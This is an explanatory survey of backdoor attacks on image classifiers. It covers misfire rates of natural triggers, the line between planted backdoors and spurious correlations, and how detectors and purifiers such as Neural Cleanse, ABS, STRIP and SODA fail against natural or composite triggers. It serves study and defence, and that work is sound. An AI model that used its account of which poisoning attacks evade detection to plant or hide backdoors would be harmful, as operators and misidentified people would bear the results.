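Look-alikes set off one trigger far more easily than the other, but this difference may not be inherent to sunglasses and beards. In the earlier study, the response to other sunglasses rose from almost zero to 100% when three people were removed from the training set.

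### How many misfires a day

These percentages cover people already wearing the trigger or something like it, so the number of misfires in practice also depends on how common such people are.

Suppose a face recognition system checks 10,000 faces a day, and 4% of them have sunglasses on. If the backdoor responds to any sunglasses on anyone, with an attack success rate of 97%, it misfires 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.97 = 388 times a day.

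Suppose the trigger also requires a second attribute, such as a red scarf, that 1% of people have. If scarves and sunglasses are independent, only four people a day have both, so the backdoor misfires about four times a day. The table adds other cases, using the rates from the clean-label attack for a backdoor meant for one person.

| Backdoor | Matching faces a day | Firing rate | Misfires a day |
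|---|---|---|---|
| Any sunglasses, any person | 400 | 97% | 388 |
| Meant for one person, original attack | 400 | 13.9% | 56 |
| Meant for one person, with repel terms | 400 | 2.5% | 10 |
| Sunglasses and an independent 1% attribute | 4 | 97% | 4 |
| Sunglasses and an attribute that 10% of their wearers have | 40 | 97% | 39 |

The last row shows why independence matters. Sun hats might also be worn by 1% of people overall, but they are much more common among people in sunglasses. If one in ten sunglasses wearers has a hat, requiring the hat removes only 90% of the misfires, instead of the 99% it would remove if the two attributes were independent.

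The model also has to learn to respond only to the combination. The backdoors that Raj and colleagues planted for two accessories worn together still fired on 1.2% of pictures with only one of them. At that rate, the 396 people who wear sunglasses without the scarf would set off the backdoor about five times a day, more often than the people who wear both.

The figure of 388 could be too high or too low. If the network learns to recognise one particular model of sunglasses, and one wearer in fifty owns it, there are only about eight misfires a day. But other accessories might also trigger the backdoor. If a tenth of the faces have a hat, mask or scarf, and the backdoor fires on 20% of them, as the sunglasses backdoor did on average in the study by Wenger and colleagues, that adds 200 misfires a day.

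*Natural Backdoor Datasets* excluded human-related triggers because the most common features would accidentally activate a backdoor so often that people would notice. In face recognition, a "human eye" trigger would make the model identify almost everyone as the target.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss accidental activations. A test set of passport-style portraits contains no sunglasses, so a backdoor that would misfire 388 times a day at the entrance would not misfire once in the test. To estimate the real number, a tester needs photographs from the place where the system will be used, a count of how often the trigger and its look-alikes appear in them, and the error rate of an unpoisoned model on the same photographs. The test also has to be large enough. If 20 people try on a hat and none of them sets off the backdoor, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate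 about one such test in twenty would produce no misfires (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Who loses from a misfire

The main danger for the attacker is that the backdoor is discovered before it has been useful. If the company tests its new model on 500 photographs taken at the entrance, the any-sunglasses backdoor will misfire about 19 times, each time identifying the wearer as the same person. The independent combination will misfire 0.19 times on average, with roughly an 82% chance of no misfires during the test.

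Narrowing the trigger is also risky, because an attacker who only contributes data cannot test the finished model. If the network has learned a narrower rule than intended, the attacker discovers this only when the trigger fails in front of the camera. Wenger and colleagues point out that a failed attempt could end in arrest.

The effect on people who set off the backdoor depends on how the system uses the target's name. At an office door, the system lets a stranger in as an employee. If the target is on a police watchlist, it flags an innocent person as a suspect. The target is also harmed, because the records place them where they have never been.

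Misfires also tend to affect the same people repeatedly. The same commuters wear the same sunglasses every morning, so 388 misfires a day could mean that the system repeatedly misidentifies a few hundred people. A bandana backdoor could repeatedly misidentify someone who wears a head covering every day for religious reasons, and that person could not avoid it as easily as someone who can take off sunglasses.

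The operator has to deal with wrong admissions and complaints, but the complaints may also be the first sign of the backdoor. The system logs the names it assigns but not whether they are correct, so somebody has to compare the names with the faces to see the pattern. A sensible first step is to check whether the misidentified people were given the same name and wore the same accessory.

An attacker who wants to discredit the face recognition system, rather than get past it, has no reason to avoid accidental activations. A common trigger such as sunglasses suits this attacker better than a rare one, because bystanders wearing sunglasses cause most of the errors.

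## Hats, tennis balls and the line between backdoors and spurious correlations

If an employee wears sunglasses in most of their training photographs, a face-recognition network may identify other people in sunglasses as that employee, even though nobody has attacked it. This is a spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts a label in the training data without being part of what the label means. A planted backdoor triggered by sunglasses can produce the same mistakes, so it is not obvious that anything in the data or the trained network distinguishes an attack from an accident.

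### Hats on cats

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. They compare backdoor detection with robust statistics, which studies how to learn from data when an adversary has chosen a small share of it. Its methods can find the adversary's points because they assume the rest of the data follows a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. A detector that finds an unusual group of pictures therefore has no general basis for deciding whether they are an attack or legitimate pictures of something rare, such as an uncommon breed of cat.

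In one demonstration, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto varying numbers of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Every label in the training set was correct, and cats do sometimes wear hats, so it is unclear why a detector should flag these pictures.

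In another, they left the training data unchanged and showed that adding a small tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". They write that most definitions would count this as a backdoor attack. They also cite the developers of the ABS scanner, who found that adding antlers to pictures of other things made CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to label them "deer".

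The hat is a better example than the tennis ball, because "tennis ball" is an ImageNet class and a picture of a dog with a tennis ball does contain what the label names. Antlers are also part of what makes a deer recognisable. Neither the ball nor the antlers are spurious, although both can make a network ignore the main object. The paper gives no success rates for the hat or the ball, so its demonstrations show that such triggers exist but not how reliable they are.

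In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues found features in ImageNet that fit the definition more closely. They searched the internal representations of an unpoisoned classifier for features that predict a class without belonging to it. Some of these features were enough to produce the label in pictures that didn't contain the object.

### Measuring the strength of a feature

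Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a hat". The feature's support is the set of training images that have the property. A trigger is a feature in this sense, and its support includes all the poisoned images.

They then measure how much a network's predictions depend on the number of training images with the feature. For each image, they calculate a margin, the network's score for the image's label minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means the network predicts the image's label, which is the attacker's label if the image has a false one.

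The output function g(k) is the average margin on images with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other images with it. The strength of the feature is the gain from adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

In this invented example, three features each have a support of six images. Because the image under test is left out, at most five of the six can be in the training set.

| k | g(k), red square | g(k), rare dog breed | g(k), grass |
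|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | −1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | −3.2 | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

At k = 3, the red square has a strength of 1.8 − (−0.2) = 2.0, the rare breed has 0.7 and grass has 0. A fourth picture with the square is enough to make the backdoor work. A fourth picture of the breed also helps a good deal, because the network has few others to learn from. Another picture with grass changes nothing, because the network can already label these pictures from their other features.

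To estimate these quantities on real data, Khaddaj and colleagues ran the red-square attack on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 1%. They trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. For each image, they took the networks not trained on it, grouped them by the number of poisoned images in their training data, and averaged the margin within each group. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily with that number, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

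The estimate covers only part of the curve. The 1% amounts to 500 images, so a random half contains about 250 of them, and nearly all the networks must have been trained on between 220 and 280. The experiment shows that the square's strength was positive in that range, but it doesn't show how the backdoor first appeared.

### Treating the strongest feature as the attack

The detector proposed in the paper assumes that the trigger is stronger, by at least some amount δ, than every other feature in the training set with the same number of supporting images. The comparison sets k to the number of supporting images in an average training subset, which is half the total when each network trains on half the data.

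Khaddaj and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defence to single out the weaker one. They also argue that an effective backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned training images. The network does badly on triggered images when trained on no poisoned images and well when trained on all of them, so the margin must rise steeply somewhere in between.

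The detector works in four steps:

1. Train 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data and record their margins.
2. For each training image, fit a simple model that predicts its margin by adding up a weight for every other image in the subset. A large weight means that the other image helps the network with this one.
3. Search for groups of images that help each other much more than the remaining images help them.
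4. Score each image by how often it appears in such groups, remove the highest-scoring 10% of the training set and train a new network.

The link between these weights and strength is that s(k) is roughly the average weight between two images with the feature, minus the average weight that images without the feature have for images with it. The paper proves that the group with the largest total is exactly the set of poisoned images if

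δ > 2pC √ε n^(1/4).

Here p is the number of poisoned images, n is the size of the training set, ε is the average squared error of the fitted models and C is a constant. The paper gives no value for C, so a user cannot check whether the guarantee's condition holds. The proof also assumes that the search is exact and that p is known. An exact search is far too slow, so the detector instead tries ten group sizes with 1,000 random starting points for each.

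The approximate version still worked well. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 15.7–99.2% to 0.8–3.6%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The best rival method kept more clean accuracy and did equally well against six attacks, but left ASRs of 9.9% and 26.1% for the other two.

All eight attacks used a black pixel, a small black square or a set of small patterns. The researchers did not test the detector on the hats, even though the hats were their reason for rethinking the problem. Their argument that the margin must rise steeply also applies poorly to the hats, because the training images with hats all show cats, and a network that has never seen a cat in a hat would probably label most of them correctly. The assumption did hold for clean-label attacks with the small patterns, so it may hold for hats too, but this would need to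 be tested.

### When the detector removes the wrong pictures

The strongest-feature assumption failed in one of the eight attacks, which mislabeled 5% of the training set. The networks had been trained on so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Strength estimates then ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one only 60.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Training each network on 30% of the data instead of 50% raised this to 99.3%, because the networks were trained on fewer poisoned images and had not yet fully learned the trigger.

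The same thing can happen in the invented example. Suppose the network learns the red square from a single picture, so that g(k) jumps from −4.0 to 2.9 and stays there. The square's strength at k = 3 is then zero, which makes the rare breed the strongest feature. The detector would discard the rare-breed images and keep the poisoned ones.

It would also discard the dogs if nobody had poisoned the data, because some feature is always the strongest. The new network would stop recognising these dogs, as its margin on the breed would fall back to −1.5. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves use a rare breed as an example of a strong feature, and they note that many features a network needs appear in only a few training images.

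Removing a fixed 10% makes such losses likely. On CIFAR-10, that is 5,000 images, so if an attacker has mislabeled 1.5% of the training set (750 images), at least 4,250 of the removed images are clean. The small average loss of accuracy does not rule out a large loss for one rare kind of picture. To avoid this, someone would have to look at the groups the detector finds and decide which ones belong in the dataset. This is easy for a red square but harder for a group of cats in hats.

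### Backdoors that nobody planted

The 2022 version of *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, by Tao and colleagues, covers 56 normally trained networks: 40 that classify images, 14 that classify text and two that analyse computer code. The study found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every network. The researchers count a weakness as a backdoor if the network is accurate on ordinary inputs but a single transformation changes its answer on most inputs to one chosen class, while a person would still give the original answer.

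They used planted attacks from earlier research as templates. For each type of trigger, a program adjusted the transformation to reduce

classification error towards the target class + λ × penalty.

The penalty, weighted by λ, grows sharply as the change to the image approaches a set limit. For most triggers, the search used 100 images for a CIFAR-10 network and 300 for an ImageNet network. A natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart.

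The table shows results for 20 CIFAR-10 networks, using the best target class found for each. The ASR is measured over images of all classes.

| Type of trigger | Change to the image | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Covers a small area | 88.3% |
| Reflection | Blends in a second pattern | 79.7% |
| Colour filter | Changes the colours | 68.0% |
| Sunrise style | Changes the overall style | 89.8% |
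| Composite | Replaces half of the image | 99.95% |
| Warping | Bends the lines slightly | 31.5% |

Even the warping result is above the 10% expected from random guessing, but Tao and colleagues consider it a failure. The composite result is less impressive than it looks because the trigger may not meet the study's own definition. If half of a dog picture shows an aeroplane, a person might reasonably answer "aeroplane" too.

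Patches are stronger evidence. The 22 × 22 pixel patch from an ordinary ImageNet network was much smaller than the planted patch, and it changed the network's prediction to the target class on 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images.

To test whether the training data caused the weaknesses, the researchers designed triggers to work on three CIFAR-10 networks, then tried them on five others with different architectures. Most still had an ASR above 70%, which suggests that the networks' shared training data was the cause. Changing the training settings did not remove the weaknesses, though smaller batches lowered the ASR by about 20 points.

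A program with access to the network designed these triggers, and an attacker would have to edit every test image to use them, so they are not natural features like a green car or a hat. The study shows that a network can behave as if it had a backdoor without any poisoning, but it provides little evidence of how often everyday objects have this effect.

### Features that belong to the class

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) argue that planted and natural triggers do differ in what they are made of. They give the example of an ordinary ImageNet classifier that labelled 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird, when a 25 × 25 pixel patch resembling a junco's eye and beak was added. They regard such weaknesses as inevitable between similar classes and see no reason to blame the people who trained the network.

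Their method first finds the smallest set of internal features that separates the two classes. Swapping the values of these features between a hummingbird picture and a junco picture must make the classifier label each as the other. The method then finds the features that separate hummingbird pictures with the trigger from the same pictures without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger consists of features that already distinguish the classes, and the method treats it as natural.

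They tested this on networks from TrojAI, a US government competition to detect backdoored models. In one round, up to 40% of the 552 clean networks had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. An existing scanner found 254 of 276 networks with a planted polygon trigger but also wrongly flagged 218 clean ones. The new check reduced the false alarms to 19, but also reduced the number of backdoored networks found to 198.

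The problem continued after the competition's early rounds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still lists false alarms from natural weaknesses in clean networks as a primary concern.

This approach handles the tennis ball and the antlers sensibly, because both belong to the class they trigger. Green paint does not distinguish birds from cars, so the method should treat the green-car trigger as planted. How it treats the hat depends on the defender's sample of cat pictures. The hat is foreign to the class if the sample contains no hats, but it helps separate cats from other animals if the sample comes from the poisoned dataset and many of its cats wear hats. Accidental spurious features have the same ambiguity, so the method separates features that belong to a class from those that do not, and only indirectly separates accidents from attacks.

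### What spurious-correlation research adds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, make the case for equivalence formally. Let Y be the label and Z the trigger. In the poisoned images, the trigger always comes with the target label, so

P(Y = target | trigger present, poisoned data) = 1.

In the real world, the trigger has no effect on what the picture shows. The relationship between the trigger Z and the label Y therefore differs between the training data and the world, which is how they define a spurious correlation. The argument holds whether the labels are false or correct.

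A natural trigger usually also appears in some correctly labelled training images, so the probability would be below 1, but the two relationships would still differ. The larger limitation is that the argument shows only that a planted trigger is a spurious feature, not that every spurious feature is a backdoor. It also does not apply to the tennis ball, because a tennis ball is highly relevant to the label "tennis ball".

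Most well-known spurious correlations involve a large part of a dataset, such as water behind most pictures of waterbirds, while poisoning usually involves very little. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, showed that networks can also learn spurious correlations from very few examples, so the amount of data involved does not reliably separate the two. They cite a network whose training data included one photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background, and which became more likely to predict "Tony Blair" for anyone in front of pink.

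In their own experiments, they added a pattern to a few correctly labelled training images of one class. Their strongest random pattern had a clear effect when added to one to three images out of at least 50,000. They measured the share of test images for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. This is a much weaker standard than ASR, because the predicted class need not change. Clean accuracy hardly changed, ranging from 87.6% to 89.3% across all the CIFAR-10 networks, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

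They also tested real scenery, using photographs labelled by object and setting. They removed a setting such as autumn from the training set, then put back ten autumn pictures that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, the network became significantly more likely to give that object's label to other things photographed in the same setting. The other four showed no clear effect, and a statistically significant effect can still be small. Nobody edited an image or changed a label, so this test is closer to a real accident than the one with pasted hats.

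Recent work suggests that networks learn backdoors differently from ordinary tasks. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a simple branch alongside a network's deeper layers. Under five attacks, the simple branch mainly learned the backdoor and the deeper one mainly learned the ordinary task. The paper attributes this to poisoned images sharing similar triggers, which a few neurons can recognise.

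But spurious correlations are also typically easy to learn. Liu, Tang and colleagues describe methods that first train a simple network, then give the images it misclassifies more weight when training the final one. The simple network misclassifies these images because the easy feature is missing or misleading. Ease of learning may therefore help distinguish backdoors and spurious correlations from the features that define a class, but not from each other. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) accordingly treats the two as related faults and tries to correct both with one method.

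### Four ways to draw the line

The table applies four possible criteria to the hat, the tennis ball and the green car from the 2018 federated-learning experiment. The answers in the removal row are predictions, since nobody seems to have run that test on these examples.

| A backdoor exists if... | Green car | Hat | Tennis ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| some training labels are wrong | Yes | No | No |
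| the feature overrides the object | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| removing identified examples and retraining removes the behaviour | Yes | Yes | No |
| someone intended it | Yes | Yes | No |

Wrong labels are useful evidence of an attack, but they are a poor way to define one. The hat attack and other clean-label attacks, such as Refool, use only correct labels. Honest annotators can also mislabel images, and if a careless one labelled 27 green cars as birds, the network could learn the same association it learned from the attacker.

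How strongly a feature overrides the object does not cleanly separate backdoors from spurious correlations, even though people tend to think of a backdoor as a switch and a spurious correlation as a bias. The green car worked like a switch at first, at least on its three test photographs. The hat is described only as skewing predictions, and there is no rate for it or for the tennis ball. One of the planted clean-label attacks in the study by Khaddaj and colleagues had an ASR of just 15.7%, while the patch found in an unpoisoned ImageNet network reached 93.8%, so a strict threshold would exclude the planted backdoor and include the accidental one.

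Removing the cause of each effect separates the cases more clearly. A new network trained without the relabelled green cars should not associate green paint with birds. Without the pasted hats, most of the preference for "cat" should disappear, unless hats are already common among ImageNet's cats. No small group of pictures is responsible for the tennis ball's effect, so removing its cause would mean removing the tennis-ball class.

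However, this criterion separates behaviour with a few identifiable causes from behaviour with many, and some accidental behaviour also has few causes. The ten autumn pictures would count as a backdoor, because the experiment compared against networks trained without them. The criterion also requires full retraining. Yang and colleagues tried two quicker methods of making a network forget specific examples, and neither removed the spurious correlation. Somebody also has to find the responsible examples first, which is the problem the strongest-feature detector was meant to solve.

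Using intent to tell backdoors from spurious correlations best fits the ordinary meaning of "backdoor". *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of networks that analyse computer code, also uses intent to separate natural backdoors, which are shortcuts that a network learns from clean but biased data, from planted ones, which are associations that an attacker creates on purpose.

However, intent need not leave any trace. Suppose a photographer who likes dressing up cats uploads the same pictures an attacker would have made. The two datasets would be identical, and so would the networks trained on them, but only the attacker's network would have a backdoor. No detector that examines only the data or the network could tell the two cases apart. An investigator would need other evidence, such as who supplied the pictures and whether that person stood to gain.

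Whether someone planted the trigger matters for deciding whether to trust the supplier again, but the repair is the same either way. The risk of misuse is also similar, since anyone who discovers that a hat works can put one on. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a kind of planted backdoor that has no accidental counterpart, because only someone with a secret key can activate it, whereas anyone with a green car can activate a green-car backdoor.

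## How detectors and purifiers work, and where natural triggers defeat them

Most defences look for a property that triggers have and ordinary images lack, such as being very small or having an unusual effect on a few neurons. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence has to rely on some such assumption. Many of the usual assumptions hold for a stamped square but not for a natural trigger such as a green car.

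### Neural Cleanse and the smallest patch

Trigger inversion needs only the trained network and some correctly labelled images. For each class, the method in *Neural Cleanse* searches for a patch that pushes images of all other classes into that one. The patch has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives every pixel a value from 0 to 1, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original. A pixel x becomes

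x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

The search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

classification error towards the class + λ × sum of the mask values.

The first term makes the patch effective and the second keeps it small. The program changes the weight λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

The sum of the mask values is roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. If an attacker has planted a small square, the target class should need a much smaller patch than the others, because the square alone is enough. To decide whether a mask is unusually small, the method calculates

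anomaly index = distance from the median mask size / (1.4826 × median of these distances).

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A small mask with an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Suppose nine of a network's ten classes have masks of 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 100, 102, 103 and 105 pixels. The table shows the result for two possible sizes of the tenth mask.

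| | Tenth mask: 20 pixels | Tenth mask: 92 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all ten masks | 99 | 99 |
| Distance of the tenth from the median | 79 | 7 |
| Median of all ten distances | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Anomaly index of the tenth | 15.2 | 1.35 |

The method flags the 20-pixel mask but not the 92-pixel one. If the attacker's target were the class with the 92-pixel mask, that mask would not even be the smallest, because an untargeted class has a 90-pixel mask.

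In the original tests, the planted triggers covered about 1% or 7% of the image. All six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. A large trigger can still be detected, because the search looks for the smallest patch that works rather than the attacker's own. For one planted square of 3,481 pixels, it found an effective patch of size 311.

Natural triggers can escape detection in two ways. The smallest patch that imitates the feature may be about as large as the patches for other classes. The backdoor may also affect only one source class. If a backdoor makes the classifier label green cars as birds, there may be no small patch that makes it label ships and dogs as birds too. A defender could search each pair of source and target classes separately, but ten classes would need 90 searches instead of 10.

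Neural Cleanse flags a network when its anomaly index exceeds 2. For the composite backdoors of Lin and colleagues, the index on CIFAR-10 averaged 1.26 over ten runs, compared with 1.37 for a clean network. On traffic signs it was 1.60, compared with 1.57. The scan of their face-recognition network had not finished after four days. Refool and GCB also stayed below 2. On the models in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Neural Cleanse flagged the correct target class only 16% of the time, compared with 10% for picking one of ten classes at random.

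### Stimulating single neurons

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) reconstructs a possible trigger from neurons that change the label when stimulated. It then adds this trigger to clean images and measures the share whose label changes. For a stamped patch, that share is often above 90%.

ABS assumes that the trigger strongly activates a few neurons that ordinary images leave mostly inactive. A composite trigger relies on features the network already uses to recognise aeroplanes and cars. Lin and colleagues found that a stamped patch raised the highest activations in the hidden layers far more than their composite trigger did. This explains why ABS could not distinguish a network backdoored with their full attack from a clean one, although it easily detected the version that had learned the cropping edge.

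Lin and colleagues' defence, which mixes random pairs of pictures, detected all their CIFAR-10 backdoors. But it was too slow for the face network, which has 822,403 possible pairs of people, and it would need to search far more combinations to find a trigger that combines three or four people.

Scanning for larger patterns also causes false alarms. In one round of the TrojAI competition, the planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. Liu, Shen and colleagues found that when they let ABS search for patterns of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks. A large enough patch can show most of an object from another class, and a clean network will respond to it.

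### Filtering the training set

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned images directly. Two common methods use the network's internal representation of each image. Activation clustering splits the images that share a label into two groups and treats one as suspicious if it is much smaller than the other. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the representations of images with the same label vary most, and removes the images that lie furthest along it. Both methods work best when the poisoned images are a minority of their class and the network represents them differently from the rest.

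In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, activation clustering found 9.7% of the poisoned photographs. Spectral signatures found 65%, but removing the flagged photographs and retraining reduced the attack success rate by only 4%.

The 20% poison rate probably explains much of this. Removing 65% of the 625 poisoned photographs in a ten-class dataset leaves about 219, which is still 8% of the training set if the filter removes no clean photographs. Most of the photographs with the target label are poisoned, so a filter that treats the smaller group as poisoned may flag the clean ones instead. The poisoned photographs also show many different objects, such as guitars and motorcycles, so they may not form a single group.

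The 65% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because it leaves out clean photographs flagged by mistake. Discarding a random 65% of the target class would, on average, remove the same share of the poisoned photographs.

### Blending each input with other pictures

STRIP checks images as they arrive. It blends each one with several clean pictures in turn and measures how uncertain the network's predictions are. The measure is entropy,

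H = −sum over classes of p log₂ p,

where p is the probability that the network gives to a class. Entropy is zero if one class gets all the probability, and about 3.3 if ten classes share it equally. A horse blended with a ship should produce an uncertain prediction. A horse with a red square should still produce a confident "dog", because the square remains visible in the blend. STRIP therefore rejects images whose average entropy is low.

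STRIP works only if the trigger dominates whatever the defender blends it with. If the trigger is a pair of jeans partly hidden behind a guitar, blending the photograph with a picture of a ship may leave the jeans too faint to produce a confident prediction. STRIP detected 4% of the poisoned photographs in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*. The user sets its threshold by accepting a small share of false alarms on clean images, so 4% may be little better than chance. These backdoors were also weak, which may have helped them evade detection.

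GCB's backdoor is much stronger, but STRIP still could not separate its triggered images from clean ones. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because clean images already contain the trigger feature to varying degrees.

### Cleaning the image

Defenders can purify an input in several ways:

- **Inpainting** cuts out the region that most influenced the prediction and uses a generative network to fill the gap.
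- **Diffusion purification** adds random noise to the whole image, then uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into realistic pictures, to rebuild it.
- **Reflection removal** separates the scene behind the glass from the reflection and keeps only the scene.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define semantic triggers using X, the set of ordinary inputs, and this definition also helps explain why a good purifier can fail. A purifier should turn any input into a similar picture in X and hardly change a picture that is already there. It removes a stamped square because a photograph with one is outside X. But a photograph of a green car is already in X, so the purifier preserves the green paint and the backdoor fires.

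Stronger cleaning can also remove features the classifier needs. A diffusion defence could add enough noise to hide a pair of sunglasses, but a model trained on portraits may generate them again. Even more noise might remove the sunglasses, along with the details that identify the person. For a composite trigger, the defence would have to erase an aeroplane or a car, which the classifier is supposed to recognise.

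Inpainting partly avoids this problem because it can remove meaningful content. If it replaced the sunglasses with generated eyes, the backdoor would probably not fire, though a face-recognition network might misidentify the person because the eyes are wrong. But inpainting requires finding the trigger first, and heat maps often missed the jeans in the Open Images experiment. A sunset tint covers the whole picture, so there is no separate region to replace.

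A defender who knows the type of trigger can use a specialised tool against it. Liu, Ma and colleagues tested this on the German traffic signs, giving the defender full knowledge of the trigger. A reflection-removal network reduced Refool's ASR only from 91.67% to 85.01%, while denoising reduced the CL attack's ASR from 78.03% to 18.18% and subtracting the stripes reduced SIG's from 73.26% to 17.29%.

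Liu, Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to Refool's use of varied reflections rather than the fixed patterns of the other attacks. The stripes were also much easier to remove, because the defender knew exactly what to subtract. The result shows that the 2020 removal tool left enough of the reflection to activate the backdoor, but a better tool might remove enough to prevent this.

General image corruption was even less effective against GCB. Xu and colleagues compressed test images, changed their colours, or shifted and distorted them. The ASR stayed between 98.4% and 100%, while clean accuracy fell to between 77.6% and 84.9%.

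### Repairing the network

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Fine-tuning trains the network further on clean images. Fine-pruning first deletes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on them. But a backdoor with a natural trigger may depend on neurons that also respond to ordinary features, and the defender needs to keep those neurons.

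Liu, Ma and colleagues compared Refool with the same two attacks. They fine-tuned only the last layer of each network, using clean images equal to 10% of the training data. CL's ASR fell from 78.3% to 20% after one pass, and SIG's fell from 73% to 25% after four. Refool's was still above 60% after 15 passes. Retraining the whole network would have been a harder test, because it would also have changed the layers that detect reflections.

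Pruning produced a similar pattern. Removing 60% of the neurons cut CL's ASR to 8.3%, and removing 50% cut SIG's to 16.5%. Refool's ASR stayed much higher than either until the defender had removed 80%.

GCB also survived fine-pruning. Xu and colleagues then tested nine newer defences, some that filter the data during training and others that repair the trained network. Six left GCB's ASR at 100%. PIPD reduced it to 87.7% and ReBack to 71.6%. Only MSPC worked well, cutting it to 23.9% with a clean accuracy of 91.5%. On average, the nine defences left an ASR of 87.0% for GCB, 53.2% for FLIP and 11.0% for the stamped patch.

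MSPC multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same, since a backdoored prediction is less likely to change than an ordinary one. It also reduced FLIP's ASR to 17.2%, but an attack that warps the image still had an ASR of 54.2%. It is unclear why MSPC succeeded against GCB when the other methods did not.

ABL isolates the training images that a network learns fastest, because networks usually learn a backdoor before the ordinary task. It fails against GCB because the network learns GCB's relabelled photographs relatively slowly. Xu and colleagues think the difference between the natural training trigger and the exaggerated test trigger also defeats other defences.

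GCB changes only labels, yet five training methods designed for noisy labels failed against it, probably because they are built to handle random mistakes and GCB's are systematic. CleanLab, which uses a model's predicted probabilities to find likely labelling errors, also failed, because the model was as confident about many poisoned images as about clean ones. The DINOv2 check that exposed most of FLIP's false labels would be worth trying on GCB.

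### Comparing features instead of sizes

EX-RAY, a method by Liu, Shen and colleagues, supplements a scanner such as ABS. It treats a trigger as natural if the trigger's features already distinguish the two classes. The scanner can then search for larger triggers, and EX-RAY discards many of the extra false alarms that result.

One clean network in the TrojAI competition had two classes of traffic sign that were both blue octagons, with different small symbols in the middle. ABS found a patch that resembled one of the symbols and made the network confuse the two signs, so it wrongly reported a backdoor. EX-RAY found that the patch and the real difference between the signs involved mostly the same neurons, so it labeled the network clean. In a backdoored network, a planted purple polygon involved many neurons that had little to do with the difference between the classes.

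A simpler comparison of internal representations would not have distinguished the planted trigger from the natural one. Liu, Shen and colleagues measured how far the representations of triggered images were from those of genuine target-class images. The distance was 0.59 for the planted polygon and 0.74 for the natural patch, so the planted trigger looked more natural. When they used only the most important neurons, the distances were 0.22 and 0.21, too close to tell the two apart.

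In tests on thousands of networks, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%. Liu, Shen and colleagues call this increase small, but it would matter when deciding whether a network is safe to use. They also report that ABS with EX-RAY can detect composite and reflection backdoors on CIFAR-10. The combination depends on ABS finding a working trigger first, and EX-RAY can clear a planted trigger if it resembles the target class.

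### Measuring what each neuron causes

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, propose a method designed for semantic backdoors, called SODA. It does not reconstruct a trigger to detect the backdoor. Instead, it changes each neuron in the last layer before the output and measures the effect on the class scores. For a neuron h and a class c, the effect is

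|average score for c − average score for c after adding 1 to h|.

Adding 1 matters because the defender's clean images may never activate the neurons that respond to the trigger. The method then has four steps:

1. For each class, list the effects of all the neurons and calculate how well this list correlates with the average list for the other classes.
2. Treat a class with an unusually low correlation as the target class.
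3. Run clean images from the other classes through the network. The class whose images get an unusually high score for the target class is the source class.
4. Retrain only the weights connected to the responsible neurons, using clean images and artificial examples of the attack. To make these examples, the program alters source-class images until the network assigns them to the target class, then gives them their correct label.

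In one example, the attacker relabelled pictures of an 8 on a blue background as 3. The correlation for class 3 was 0.45, while those for the other nine classes ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. By Neural Cleanse's formula, 0.45 has an anomaly index of about 4.4, well above the threshold. Retraining then reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to zero and clean accuracy from 98.2% to 97.5%.

The evidence for the source class was weaker. Pictures of an 8 had the highest average score for class 3, at 1.67, but pictures of a 5 were fairly close, at 1.08. The same formula gives the 8s an index of only about 1.6, so this step may use a looser rule than the paper describes. Some digits also look alike without any attack. To allow for this, SODA ignores pairs of classes that each get high scores for the other.

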